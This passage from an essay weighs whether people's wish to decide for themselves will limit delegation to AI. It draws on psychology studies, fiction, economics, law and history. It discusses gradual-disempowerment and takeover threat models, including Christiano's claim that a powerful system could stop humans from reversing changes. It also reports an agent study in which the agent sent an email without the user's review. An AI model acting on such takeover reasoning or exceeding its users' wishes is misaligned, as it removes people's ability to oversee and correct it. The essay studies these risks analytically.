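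He also assumes that losing autonomy is a harm for which no reward can compensate. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that keeping decisions becomes illogical. If nothing could make up for the loss, a person who insisted on choosing her own job and did worse in it would be logical. Krook can avoid the contradiction by saying that people will give up autonomy without thinking about what it is worth, and he does say that they are too eager to trade liberty for convenience. But his conclusion then depends on a claim about how people behave, which needs evidence.

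Krook's evidence is mostly about habits. He cites a survey by Microsoft researchers of 319 people who use generative AI at work, in which those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. They spent less effort gathering and combining information and more checking what the AI produced. Krook concludes that their other skills have wasted away. The survey can't show that, because people who have stopped doing something may still be able to do it.

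His main example, however, suggests that the wish to decide can survive. A court put the singer Britney Spears under a conservatorship in 2008, and her father gained control of her money, her work and her daily schedule. In June 2021, after 13 years of this, she told a judge, "I just want my life back." But she hadn't chosen the arrangement, she could see exactly who was running her life, and she had kept touring and choreographing throughout. A person who gradually comes to rely on an assistant she likes has none of these reminders. The case is good evidence that the wish can outlast a long period of imposed control, but we can't infer much from it about control that people hand over gradually and by choice.

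### The Whispering Earring

Scott Alexander's short story *The Whispering Earring* (2012) imagines a gradual handover of decisions. The earring whispers advice that is always better than what its wearer would have thought of. It first advises the wearer to take it off, and if ignored, never says so again. It begins with large decisions, moves on to bedtimes and breakfasts, and eventually directs each movement of the wearer's muscles. Wearers become prosperous and well loved, and none has ever regretted following its advice. By the time they die, the thinking parts of their brains have withered and the parts that handle reflexes have swollen.

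The story is disturbing because no wearer makes another mistake after the first one. Each piece of advice is worth taking, so a sensible person would never stop following it, yet by the end nobody is deciding anything. The story is a good argument against expecting regret to limit delegation. Wearers would have given the earring perfect scores if researchers had asked them to rate it, as Claude's users rate their conversations.

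But this result depends on the story's assumptions. The earring is never wrong and has no interests of its own, whereas real systems occasionally give their users an unpleasant surprise. More importantly, the earring aims at the wearer's happiness, yet never seems to conclude that he would be happier working something out himself. If people need to feel competent to do well, as self-determination theory holds, such a good adviser would often tell them to try it alone. The earring can take over every decision only if deciding adds almost nothing to a happy life, which is the point in dispute.

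The earring's first whisper may be Alexander's way of admitting this. Perhaps life without the earring would be better, but once the wearer has chosen to keep it on, obeying it is the best he can do at each later step. In that case, the only decision that mattered came before he had any experience of the earring, and the lesson is to think hard before starting to use it.

We also can't learn from the story whether people lose the ability to think or the wish to think first, because the wearer loses both together. The story doesn't include anyone who has lost the ability but kept the wish. Such a person would be much less content and might take the earring off.

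### When people push back

The psychologist Jack Brehm argued in *A Theory of Psychological Reactance* (1966) that people who feel a freedom is under threat want it more and try to restore it. Michael Mazis, Robert Settle and Dennis Leslie tested this in *Elimination of Phosphate Detergents and Psychological Reactance* (1973), a well-known study of a ban on laundry detergents that contained phosphates. They found that women in Miami, which had the ban, rated the forbidden detergents more highly than women in Tampa, which didn't. If people react to machines in the same way, losing decisions to machines should strengthen their wish to decide.

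Reactance, though, requires a threat that people can see, and perhaps one they can still do something about. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (2012), Kristin Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons told participants that a lower speed limit was coming. Those who believed it was certain liked it more than a comparison group did, while those who thought it might still fail liked it less. People may therefore resist while a machine is taking over a decision, but accept the loss once it seems permanent. If so, resentment is less likely to build up and eventually reverse a handover.

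*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) reports a study in which 20 computer science students spent 25 to 30 minutes using OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, for five everyday tasks. One task was to write to a professor, and the agent sent the email without showing it to them first. All 20 named this as the riskiest part of the task. When students rated how much they wanted the agent to check with them before acting, the average was 4.65 out of 5 for the email task and 2.85 or less for every other task. Most thought the email itself was fine. One student had told the agent to send it but still thought it should have stopped for a review.

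Pochampally and colleagues call it "delegation regret" when people regret letting an agent do something even though it did it well. High stakes alone didn't produce it. Students were fairly relaxed about letting the agent pick the right file for a graded assignment (2.40), presumably because they would still submit it themselves. They seem to have minded most when the agent did something they couldn't undo and somebody else would see.

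This is a clear sign that the students wanted the last word, and not only out of concern for quality. But they had no opportunity to take a task back. They only described what they would do, and nine of the 20 said they would use such an agent only for low-risk personal tasks. They were also new to agents. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests, which suggests that confirming may become routine once the novelty has gone. A student who insists on seeing every email this year might be clicking "send" without reading by next summer.

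Some people return to activities that machines took over long ago. Ryan Raffaelli's *Technology Reemergence* (2019) describes how cheap, more accurate quartz watches nearly destroyed Swiss mechanical watchmaking in the 1970s, and how the industry later recovered to dominate the trade in expensive watches. Plenty of people who knit or bake bread grew up in homes where nobody did, so the wish to make things seems able to appear without earlier practice. That counts against the idea that the wish disappears once machines do the work.

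However, people who take part in these revivals still rely on machines for whatever matters. The owner of a mechanical watch uses his phone when he has a train to catch. When something depends on a skill, people tend to revive it for practical reasons. The US Naval Academy dropped celestial navigation from its courses in the late 1990s and brought it back in 2015, largely because an enemy might disrupt satellite signals. Still, the case shows that an institution can decide to recover a lost skill after almost twenty years, provided that somebody still knows how to teach it.

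There is also some evidence that people still benefit from control after long dependence. In *The Effects of Choice and Enhanced Personal Responsibility for the Aged* (1976), Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin had the manager of an American nursing home tell residents on one floor that they were responsible for their own lives. These residents could choose a plant to look after and which night to see a film. Residents on another floor were told that the staff were responsible for them, and nurses watered their plants. Three weeks later the first group was more active and, by most ratings, happier. This is weak evidence, because the study compared only two floors of one home, and they may have differed in other ways. But if the result is right, people can need control even when they no longer seek it, since these residents did better with choices that, as far as we know, they hadn't asked for.

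### What would settle it

Nobody has followed the same people through years of reliance on machines while measuring skill, confidence and the wish to decide separately. An employer that plans to introduce an agent could run such a study by introducing it in some randomly chosen offices two or three years before the others. Once a year, everyone would predict how well they would do without the agent, which measures confidence, and then work for a day without it, which measures skill.

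To measure the wish to decide, researchers would need a task at which nobody can be skilled, such as choosing between the coloured shapes in the London experiment, where the outcomes were random. If people in the early offices demanded as much as the others before they let an algorithm choose, their wish to decide would have survived the loss of practice. If they demanded less each year, the wish would be weakening, and the restraining argument would be in doubt even if their skills were intact.

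AI companies could learn a lot about this question from records they already have. They could follow individual accounts from the first month to the thirtieth, including those of people who left. They could also study what users do when a service fails for a day. Users who go back to doing the work themselves have kept the ability and at least some willingness, while those who wait for the service to return may have lost one or both. Anthropic reports that people who use Claude Code now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, so any effect should show up within a few years.

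Adults who learned to decide before these systems existed may be the wrong people to study, because they know what they are giving up. A child who has always had an assistant to choose her books, settle her quarrels and plan her weekends might never develop the wish to decide for herself. Researchers will not be able to study such children as adults until the 2040s.

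## Can a society keep decisions that its members want to keep?

People may lose decisions they still want to make, because someone else often chooses what to delegate. A dispatcher at a delivery company may love planning routes, but her employer chooses whether software will plan them. She could offer to work for less to keep the task, which would be a kind of control premium. But if the software saves the company more than her whole wage, no pay cut would be enough.

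The company may also reach this point without making a large decision. It lets software plan the Sunday routes, then the bank holidays, then the routes of anyone who is off sick. Nobody has a good reason to object to any of these steps, and the company could easily reverse each one at the time. Ten steps later, no one at the company knows the roads well enough to plan a route, and customers expect delivery times that it can meet only by using the software.

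Competition adds pressure from outside. LIFFE, London's futures exchange, belonged to its members, many of whom made their living on a trading floor where people shouted prices at one another. In the mid-1990s, most trading in German government bond futures took place there. *Competition Between Exchanges* (Cantillon and Yin, 2008) describes how that market moved to a rival exchange in Frankfurt, which attracted traders with cheap electronic trading that was also available from other countries. By the end of 2000, LIFFE had closed its floor. The electronic system only matched buyers with sellers, and people still decided what to trade, so the members lost a way of working more than they lost decisions. But the members who wanted to keep the floor couldn't, even though they were among the exchange's owners.

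Competition can shift decisions to machines without changing what anyone wants. In the control premium experiments, many participants paid nothing to decide for themselves, while others paid a lot. If company owners differ in the same way, those who care least about deciding will delegate first. If delegation is profitable, their companies will grow at the expense of the rest, and the typical surviving owner will care less about deciding than the typical person does.

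### One extra percentage point

An invented example shows how much a small advantage could matter. Two groups start with equal wealth. One keeps its decisions in human hands and grows 5% a year, while the other delegates to machines and grows faster, at a rate *d*. After *t* years, the first group's share of the total is

1 / (1 + ((1 + *d*) / 1.05)ᵗ).

The table gives the results after 50 years, with each group's starting wealth set at 1.

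| Growth of the delegating group | Its wealth | First group's wealth | First group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% a year | 18.4 | 11.5 | 38% |
| 10% a year | 117.4 | 11.5 | 9% |

If delegation adds one percentage point to growth, raising it to 6%, the first group's share would take about 230 years to fall to a tenth, compared with 47 years if it adds five points, raising growth to 10%. Nobody knows which is closer to the real effect.

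The first group never gets poorer and ends up with more than 11 times its original wealth. For buying food or medicine, that may be all that matters. Its share of total wealth matters more for things in limited supply, such as land, and for contests such as lobbying and war, where people need to be stronger than their rivals.

The calculation doesn't account for laws. If most voters belong to the first group, they could forbid the kinds of delegation they dislike, though their country would still have to compete with others. Taxes could also close the gap in growth. If the delegating group grew at 6% and handed over 0.5% of its wealth to the first group each year, both would grow at 5.5% and stay equal. If it grew at 10%, it would have to hand over 2.5%.

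Customers might prefer companies where people make the decisions, and pay extra for that. The first group would then grow faster than 5%, and this preference would help to preserve human judgement.

Machines may also fail and cause large losses. If the delegating group grew at 6% but lost 40% of its wealth in a single disaster, it would finish with 11.1 times its starting wealth, slightly less than the group that kept its decisions. At 10% growth, it could suffer the same disaster and still finish about six times as rich as the other group. However, a failure that large, such as the collapse of a payments system, would probably hurt both groups.

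### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described an early version of this worry in *What failure looks like* (2019). He thought society might use AI to pursue goals that are easy to measure at the expense of more important ones that are hard to measure. For example, a police force can bring down the number of reported crimes without preventing any. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he explained why people might eventually be unable to go back. By then, a system much more powerful than humans could stop them. Machines would also be doing most of the work, and almost none of those doing it, human or machine, would want to reverse the changes.

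Ajeya Cotra put more weight on competition. On *Planned Obsolescence*, the blog she started with the journalist Kelsey Piper, she used the term "obsolescence regime" for a world in which people who don't rely on AI can't compete with those who do. In *Is it time for a pause?*, Cotra and Piper argued that the most important thing is to stop before training a model that could make humans entirely obsolete. Another post, *Could a company overpower nations*, gives a defensive reason for delegating. Police need cars to catch criminals in cars, and auditors may need AI to catch people who use it for fraud. A government that wants to limit delegation might therefore have to delegate much of the enforcement.

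Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann and colleagues set out the fullest version in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Their argument goes roughly like this.

1. The economy, the state and culture serve people's interests fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
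3. If machines take over the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. These systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and machines may be better at pursuing those rewards.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on changing laws and public opinion.
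6. So people could lose all meaningful influence, and perhaps even the means to stay alive, although no machine ever tried to seize power.

The argument works even if everyone wants to stay in charge. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks it also needs the premise that people who insist on directing their machines will lose to people who let their machines run on their own. This premise matters most for delegation, because without it owners could use machines for nearly all the work and still make the big decisions.

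The process could begin before any machine runs on its own. Sharma and colleagues expect that people will first have to compete with teams that combine humans and AI assistants. If these teams are more efficient, they could drive out people who work without AI, even if the teams' work reflects human values less well.

The historical evidence concerns premise 3. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that liberal democracy is a historical "aberration". He thinks it emerged because states needed educated, free citizens to compete economically and militarily. If machines can do the work and the fighting, states lose that reason to listen to citizens.

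*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes a similar point by comparing a state that lives on taxes from AI with one that lives on oil. It argues that legislators should tax AI early, while governments still have a reason to care what citizens need. The paper claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but Saudi Arabia and Oman spend heavily on jobs and services for their citizens, who mostly lack a say in how the country is run. Oil states are therefore a better warning about losing control of decisions than about losing income. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has stayed one, so it may matter a lot whether strong institutions come first.

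Pensioners are also a problem for premise 3. They do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend a lot on them, partly because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners have children who work, and that workers expect to retire one day. No democracy has had an electorate in which hardly anyone works, so we can't tell how well the vote alone would protect people.

Two recent papers disagree about whether voting will let people keep the decisions they want to keep. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a way to hold AI agents legally liable, considers the objection that AIs could come to control much of the economy. It replies, in part, that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) also expects people to keep their votes, but argues that the votes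 will stop mattering. In its account, institutions bypass human judgement because they see it as slow and expensive. People then become less able to judge, which makes the next bypass look more sensible, until they no longer know enough to contest what the machines decide.

### Who would stop it?

In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts that people may stop earning wages but doubts that humanity would lose its economic power. People would still own the capital, and machines could invest it for them. If AI systems earned wages, competition might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax whatever was left. He expects power to concentrate among a few owners, executives and officials. He guesses that all humans losing power to AI systems that do what they are told is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of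 power or a catastrophe caused by AI systems with the wrong goals. A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong also thought complete disempowerment less likely than a concentration of power, whether among some humans or in AI systems that more plainly had the wrong goals.

The economist Tyler Cowen raises a similar objection. Mowshowitz replies that owning an AI system does not mean controlling it, because many owners will choose to let theirs act independently.

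It hardly matters to the dispatcher which of them is right. If a few hundred people own the machines and keep control of them, humans still make the decisions, but nearly everyone can no longer make their own. Davidson's objection therefore makes a full handover seem less likely, but it also weakens the hope that ordinary people's wish to decide will protect them.

Davidson also questions whether people should try to keep decisions. He considers people selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand control to an AI system that was better in all these respects and really served their interests. He adds that people will have time to respond because the process is slow, and that only a few countries and companies would have to agree. Truthful AI advisers could warn their leaders in time.

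Whether slowness helps depends on what people can still undo. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. People delegate all the time while keeping the power to change the rules and replace whoever is in charge. After ten years without dispatchers, the delivery company could still pay to hire and train new ones. A country whose courts, army and tax office all depended on one another's software might find it much harder to take decisions back.

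Davidson then made the strongest case he could against his own view and found it more convincing than he had expected. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries. People who give their machines more freedom get ahead of their neighbours and adopt beliefs that justify this, such as that an AI system is entitled to pursue its own projects. Those who refuse hold a shrinking share of the world's wealth. In this scenario, competition changes what people want, so their wish to decide for themselves weakens before it can limit what they hand to machines.

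Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts portray people as onlookers to their own decline. He points out that the feedback loops in *Gradual Disempowerment* only make things worse, whereas real societies also push back. People who feel that AI threatens their freedom may organise against it, while those whose jobs depend on it defend it. He also expects the United States, the European Union and China to take different paths because their institutions differ. He uses "social singularity" for the point at which people's reaction to the AI they expect becomes strong enough to redirect its development. This could happen long before machines can do what people fear.

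His historical examples are less encouraging than the theory. The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, didn't stop the factories. The farm labourers who broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s had more success. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, in *Captain Swing* (1969), judged them the most effective machine-breakers of the century because the machines were slow to return, though they eventually did. Jedlička also warns that a revolt can strengthen the existing order if the authorities suppress it.

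Hollywood's screenwriters have a better claim to success. After a strike in 2023, their union won a contract under which studios can't make writers use AI or credit it as a writer. The contract covered all the major studios, so accepting it didn't put any of them at a disadvantage to the others. Collective action can get around competition in this way, but only among the companies it covers, and a producer outside the agreement can still use as much AI as it likes.

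### Decisions that laws reserve for people

Laws can do the same for a whole country or continent. Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has protected people from decisions that computers alone make about them, if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. The article makes exceptions for contracts, consent and cases that national or EU law permits. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand that a human step in and can contest the decision.

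The case for a need for control is strongest here. When the European Commission proposed an earlier version of the rule in 1990, it explained that people have an interest in taking part in decisions important to them. This is close to what Thibaut and Walker called process control. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a bank relies heavily on it, even though the bank is the one that formally refuses the loan.

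Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, requires that people be able to understand a high-risk system's limits, overrule its output and stop it. Its stated aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If software came to make fewer harmful mistakes without a human supervisor than with one, that aim would be a reason to remove the supervisor. People would still have a psychological need to take part in decisions, but Article 14 isn't based on that need.

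Economic interest has already delayed these rules. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026 to uses such as hiring and lending. An amending law, which the National Law Review reported in July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for those uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The Commission had argued that technical standards weren't ready and that companies needed lower costs. The EU still plans to require human oversight, but it has shown that it will postpone the requirement when its companies might otherwise fall behind.

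In September 2026 California banned employers from firing people based only on an AI's decision. Workers' economic interest probably played a large part in the ban. Unions had backed a broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October 2025, after business groups opposed it. Fear of harm matters too, since a worker may lose her income because of a mistake that no human noticed.

The ban does little to meet a worker's need to make her own decisions, because a manager still makes this one. She may have someone to plead with, but she has no more control over her career than she had before the software. The manager may not have much control either if approving the software's list becomes a formality. Article 22 has the same limit. The argument that psychological needs limit delegation to machines is about people's power over their own lives, and these laws mostly determine who else has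 power over them.

Nuclear weapons are different because the leaders who commit to keeping the decision are the ones who hold it. On November 16, 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, and their governments then stated that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Fear of harm is enough to explain this commitment. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that didn't exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm. But a leader's wish for control would also favor the commitment, since few presidents would want a machine to start a war without them.

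Both sides gave up little by making the commitment, as neither was openly planning to automate the decision. It is also only a statement, and no inspections verify it. A leader with ten minutes to respond depends on whatever warns him of incoming missiles, so he could keep the decision while software determined what he believed. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control of military systems may shrink so subtly that nobody notices until people have given up their authority.

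The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* concerns the speed of AI development, which affects every other decision on this list. Fear of harm is the obvious reason to want a slower pace. A company that has fallen behind may also want one for economic reasons, because it gains if the leaders slow down. Others may want one because they need a sense of control, since voters and legislators would have more time to work out which decisions they want to keep. But a letter can't bind anyone, and a company that slows down alone is in the same position as the group that grows at 5%.

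### Rulers who like power

Rulers rarely give up office willingly. Like Smith's slaveholders, they enjoy commanding others, and they are better placed than almost anyone to keep doing so. Their love of power might therefore seem to be a safeguard against handing all decisions to machines.

But rulers depend on soldiers, tax collectors and officials, who can disobey. In August 1991 a group of Soviet leaders tried to seize power in Moscow and failed, partly because elite troops wouldn't storm the Russian parliament. A ruler who fears this kind of refusal has good reason to want machines that follow orders. He also has to worry that rival states may become stronger if they automate their armies and factories first. So the love of power that makes him hold on to his own office also leads him to replace the people below him with machines. Those people's ability to refuse is one of the main ways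 everyone else limits what he does.

The ruler himself might stay in control. Davidson finds it hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping or the heads of AI companies would lose their power, because they would want truthful AI advisers and could get them. This assumes they could tell which advisers were truthful, something Cotra's eight-year-old heir struggles to do when he hires someone to run his company.

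The Merovingian kings of the Franks kept their title for decades after they had lost most of their power. During the seventh century, their chief official, the mayor of the palace, increasingly took over the government, which was easier because several kings came to the throne as children. The mayors led armies and controlled the grants of land that nobles wanted, so the nobles depended on them. Einhard, a courtier of Charlemagne, wrote that the last kings had little left but the royal name, long hair and a flowing beard, and that they gave foreign ambassadors the answers that others had taught them.

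Einhard had a reason to exaggerate, because Charlemagne's father, Pepin, had deposed the last of these kings. Not all the kings gave way quietly. Chilperic II sided with the enemies of the mayor Charles Martel, lost, and stayed on the throne under Charles's control. The mayors were also ambitious for their own families, whereas an AI system might have no such ambition. But ambition alone wouldn't have been enough. The mayors could take over because they had the information, the soldiers and the loyalty of the nobles, while the kings had only the right to rule.

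In about 750 Pepin asked the pope whether it was right for a king to have no power. The pope replied that whoever held the power should have the title too. Pepin had the last Merovingian, Childeric III, shorn of his long hair and sent to a monastery.

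## Could people satisfy these needs while machines decide everything important?

Nobody recorded how Childeric III felt about living in a monastery, but he may have learned to garden or copy manuscripts well and taken pride in it. If so, he met his need for mastery without making any decisions that mattered to the Franks.

If most people could find mastery and self-actualisation in games, crafts and private projects, they could let machines run the hospitals, companies and armies. The argument that psychological needs limit delegation would then fail, even though the needs are real. It works only if such substitutes fall short because people also need real stakes, meaning that something they care about outside the activity depends on how well they do it.

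### A life of games

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". The easiest way for a golfer to get a ball into a hole would be to carry it there, but she accepts the rule that she must hit it with a club because there would be no golf without that rule. A machine that gets balls into holes more reliably is therefore no use to her, however much it improves, whereas with most decisions the advantage of a good enough machine eventually outweighs the control premium.

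Suits thought that if machines met every human need, playing games would be the only thing left to do. A man could still build houses and a scientist could still look for answers, but since both could get what they wanted just by asking, they would really be playing. But Suits's hero, the Grasshopper, then said that most people might find such a life worthless unless they believed they were doing something useful, so they might persuade themselves that hand-built houses were better than machine-built ones.

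The legal philosopher John Danaher is more hopeful, arguing in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) that people should welcome the automation of work and aim for a "Virtual Utopia", where they spend their lives mostly on activities with trivial stakes. These needn't involve computers, so a village football league would count. The players can develop real skill, make real friends and treat one another well or badly. Danaher accepts that people would give up some kinds of achievement, such as scientific discoveries, but expects machines to take over much of that work anyway.

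The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a more extreme case in *Deep Utopia* (2024), in which technology removes the need for effort in leisure as well as in work. People who run to stay healthy could take a pill instead, and people who study Spanish could have it put straight into their heads. Many hobbies would then lose part of their point. Games would survive, because people can choose goals that include their own effort, such as finishing a marathon without technological help.

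Bostrom also suggests that people could give one another purposes. If a woman wants a portrait painted by her son, he has to paint it himself, even if a machine would paint it much better. This is more than a game, because she will be disappointed if he doesn't. So people can still have a real stake in doing something wherever somebody cares who does it. But it's hard to imagine most people filling their lives with such tasks.

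### Chess after Deep Blue

Chess is the usual evidence that people still enjoy an activity after machines surpass them at it. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and a later champion, Vladimir Kramnik, lost to a program that anyone could buy in 2006.

Online chess has clearly grown since machines became unbeatable, helped by the pandemic and a television series about a chess prodigy. Chess.com, the largest chess website, announced its 100 millionth member in December 2022 and its 200 millionth in 2025. Those figures overstate how many people play, since many open an account and never return. Players study with the machines, but chess sites close the accounts of people who use them during a game.

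Losing to machines may matter more to people at the top. Lee Sedol, a South Korean champion of the board game Go, lost 4–1 to DeepMind's program AlphaGo in 2016. He retired in 2019, saying that he could no longer be at the top even if he became the best human player. Most players never expected to be the best, so they have less to lose.

The popularity of chess doesn't show that games alone would satisfy these needs. Most people who play also have a job, children to raise or a roof to repair. They might enjoy chess much less if it were the most serious thing in their lives.

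### The experience machine and the result machine

In *The Experience Machine*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted while they floated in a tank. They would think they were writing a great novel or making a friend. He expected people to refuse because they want to do certain things and be a certain sort of person, not only to have the experience of these things.

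Most people refuse the experience machine's simulated life. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* cites two studies in which 84% and 71% of participants chose reality. But in the first study, 34% of those who refused had rejected the terms of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Among those who chose reality in a later study, 46% of philosophers and 39% of other participants had either rejected the terms or imagined things that weren't in the story.

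In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard reversed the question by asking students to imagine that they were already in such a machine and could leave. Only about half wanted to. Part of the usual refusal to enter may therefore be a preference for whatever life people already have. That preference would make people resist handing decisions to machines, but once machines were making those decisions, it would make people resist taking them back.

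Nozick's experience machine is also a poor objection to a life of games. A chess player isn't deceived, since she really makes her moves and beats her opponent. The example counts more against pretend control, like the dial that calmed patients with panic disorder although it controlled nothing.

Nozick's less famous result machine is closer to delegation. It produces in the world any result its user would have produced, and adds her contribution to any joint effort. For example, a novel really gets written or a patient recovers, as if she had done the work. Nozick didn't examine this machine in detail, but what disturbed him most about all such machines was "their living of our lives for us".

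Someone who cares only about results has no reason to refuse the result machine, and would probably be glad of the free time. Anyone who turns it down must value doing the thing herself. Real machines present a harder choice, because they may produce better results than their owners would. A surgeon can refuse the result machine without harming her patients, but if she refuses a machine that operates better than she does, some of them may die so that she can have a meaningful career. Leaving a decision to whoever decides worse is harder to justify when more depends on it, so the decisions with the highest stakes may be the hardest for people to keep for the sake of their needs.

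### The achievement gap

Danaher has also described what people stand to lose at work. In *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap* (2021), he and Sven Nyholm judge an achievement by four things: the value of the result, how far the person, rather than luck, produced it, how much she put into it, and whether she did so voluntarily. A lottery winner does badly on the second because she only bought a ticket.

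They argue that automation tends to reduce the first three. A warehouse worker who follows a route planned by software may walk as far as before, but she no longer works out how to fill the order. People who maintain machines are like a band's road crew, who make the concert possible without playing in it. Even people who direct machines can lose out. AlphaGo's best moves surprised its makers, who couldn't take credit for them.

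This is a good argument that automation closes off particular achievements, but a weaker one that it leaves fewer achievements overall. Machines can also make possible projects that nobody would otherwise have attempted, as they did when Sumner rewrote Bun. The net effect probably depends on how many people get to direct machines and how many only follow instructions from machines.

A chess title clearly meets three of the same four standards. The player wins it through skill, after years of practice, and by her own choice. The value of the result is doubtful, but Danaher and Nyholm allow that a result of neutral value can still be an achievement.

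But they also hold that people don't earn more praise by making a task arbitrarily harder, such as a right-handed person filling in a tax return with the left hand. This may count against games, which Suits defines by their unnecessary obstacles. A defender of games can answer that the obstacles in a good game aren't arbitrary, because they make a particular skill possible. That seems right for chess, where millions of people understand what a good move takes, but it is less clear for a private project whose difficulties mean nothing to anyone else.

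### Steering one's own future

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, asks in *Free to Optimize* how a much more intelligent agent could help people without taking over their lives. In his example, an AI aims to ensure that a person has at least $1,000,000. It predicts that she will earn $999,750, so it gives her $250. She seems to have earned almost all the money herself, but the AI would have given her the whole million if she had done nothing, so in a sense her work made no difference.

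Suppose instead that the AI gives her a million dollars whatever she does and leaves her to earn the rest. If she earns *x*, she ends up with

max(*x*, 1,000,000) under the first policy, and

1,000,000 + *x* under the second.

Under the first policy, earning an extra dollar adds nothing to her total until her earnings pass a million, while under the second it always adds something. So although the second AI gives her 4,000 times as much money, it leaves her more control over how rich she becomes.

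One view in Yudkowsky's dialogue is that this makes a person's freedom depend on the details of how the AI reaches its decisions, which would make it very hard to help anyone. A commenter on the post suggested the simpler test of asking what the AI would have done if the person had worked more or less hard.

Yudkowsky tentatively suggests that the least harmful way to help people might be to give their world better rules, stable and simple enough for people to use for their own ends. People already use gravity this way, learning how it works and building aeroplanes that fly rather than praying to it to spare them.

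If machines decided everything important, a woman who opened a café would still take a real risk, because nobody would rescue it if it failed. Cafés run by machines might put her out of business unless she found customers who liked having a human in charge. But her decision would hardly matter to the rest of society, and machines could still set interest rates and guard the borders. So even if games aren't enough, people might get the real stakes they need from their own lives, without taking part in the decisions that shape everyone else's.

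### Kaczynski and the "power process"

Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", thought modern life had already taken away the kind of struggle people need. Between 1978 and 1995 he killed three people and wounded 23 with mail bombs, and he got his manifesto into print by threatening to kill more. Ole Martin Moen (2019), in *The Unabomber's Ethics*, reconstructs Kaczynski's argument to criticise it.

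Kaczynski claimed that people need a "power process", in which they have a goal, work toward it and reach it. When survival takes little effort, he argued, people invent other goals. He called the pursuit of these goals "surrogate activities", and included most scientific research and the pursuit of more wealth than one needs to live. In his view, these activities never fully satisfy people, because only a struggle to meet real needs can.

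One of Kaczynski's reasons for thinking surrogate activities unfulfilling was that people absorbed in them are never at rest. A scientist, for example, solves one problem and immediately wants another. But the scientist may want another because the last one was enjoyable. A hunter who eats today also has to hunt again tomorrow, and Kaczynski didn't conclude that hunting was unfulfilling.

Moen also finds a double standard in how Kaczynski judged hardship. Kaczynski thought that people in pre-industrial societies could accept disease stoically because it was nobody's fault, but he didn't accept that people today might bear the problems of technology in the same way. If one counts the benefits of technology as well as its harms, his case for destroying industrial society fails, though his worry about losing control still stands.

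Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought that worry to a wider audience in his essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000). He quoted a passage by Kaczynski predicting that people would let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better, without deliberately handing over power or having it seized from them. Eventually the decisions needed to run society would become too complex for people, who would depend on the machines so heavily that switching them off would amount to suicide.

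Joy called Kaczynski's actions "murderous and, in my view, criminally insane", but admitted he "saw some merit in the reasoning". The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) said that sensationalists had seized on the quotation, although Joy was mainly worried about technologies that could copy themselves destructively.

Kaczynski believed that people need real stakes but would lose them. Each convenient technology seems prudent to adopt because it solves a pressing problem, and groups that hold back fall behind. He expected the resulting society to give everyone a wholesome hobby and to treat or re-engineer anyone who remained dissatisfied. If he was right, the need for real stakes would make handing all decisions to machines worse for people, but no less likely.

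### People who no longer have to work

Millions of people already live without having to work, and their experience offers a partial test of whether substitutes can satisfy these needs. But people who lose a job usually lose their income too, which makes the effects of the two losses hard to separate.

*Marienthal* (1933), by Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel, describes an Austrian village after its textile factory closed. The villagers had more free time but did less with it. They borrowed about half as many books from the library as before, although it had stopped charging them. But they were also very poor, and hunger may have made them less inclined to read.

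Later studies have separated the effect of losing work from the effect of losing income. In *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?* (1998), Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann followed German men over several years and found that unemployment lowered their life satisfaction much more than the lost income could explain. For *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues ran an experiment with 745 people in refugee camps in Bangladesh, giving some a job and others the same amount of money without one. The job improved well-being substantially more than the money did, and 66% of those who had a job were willing to keep working for a time without pay.

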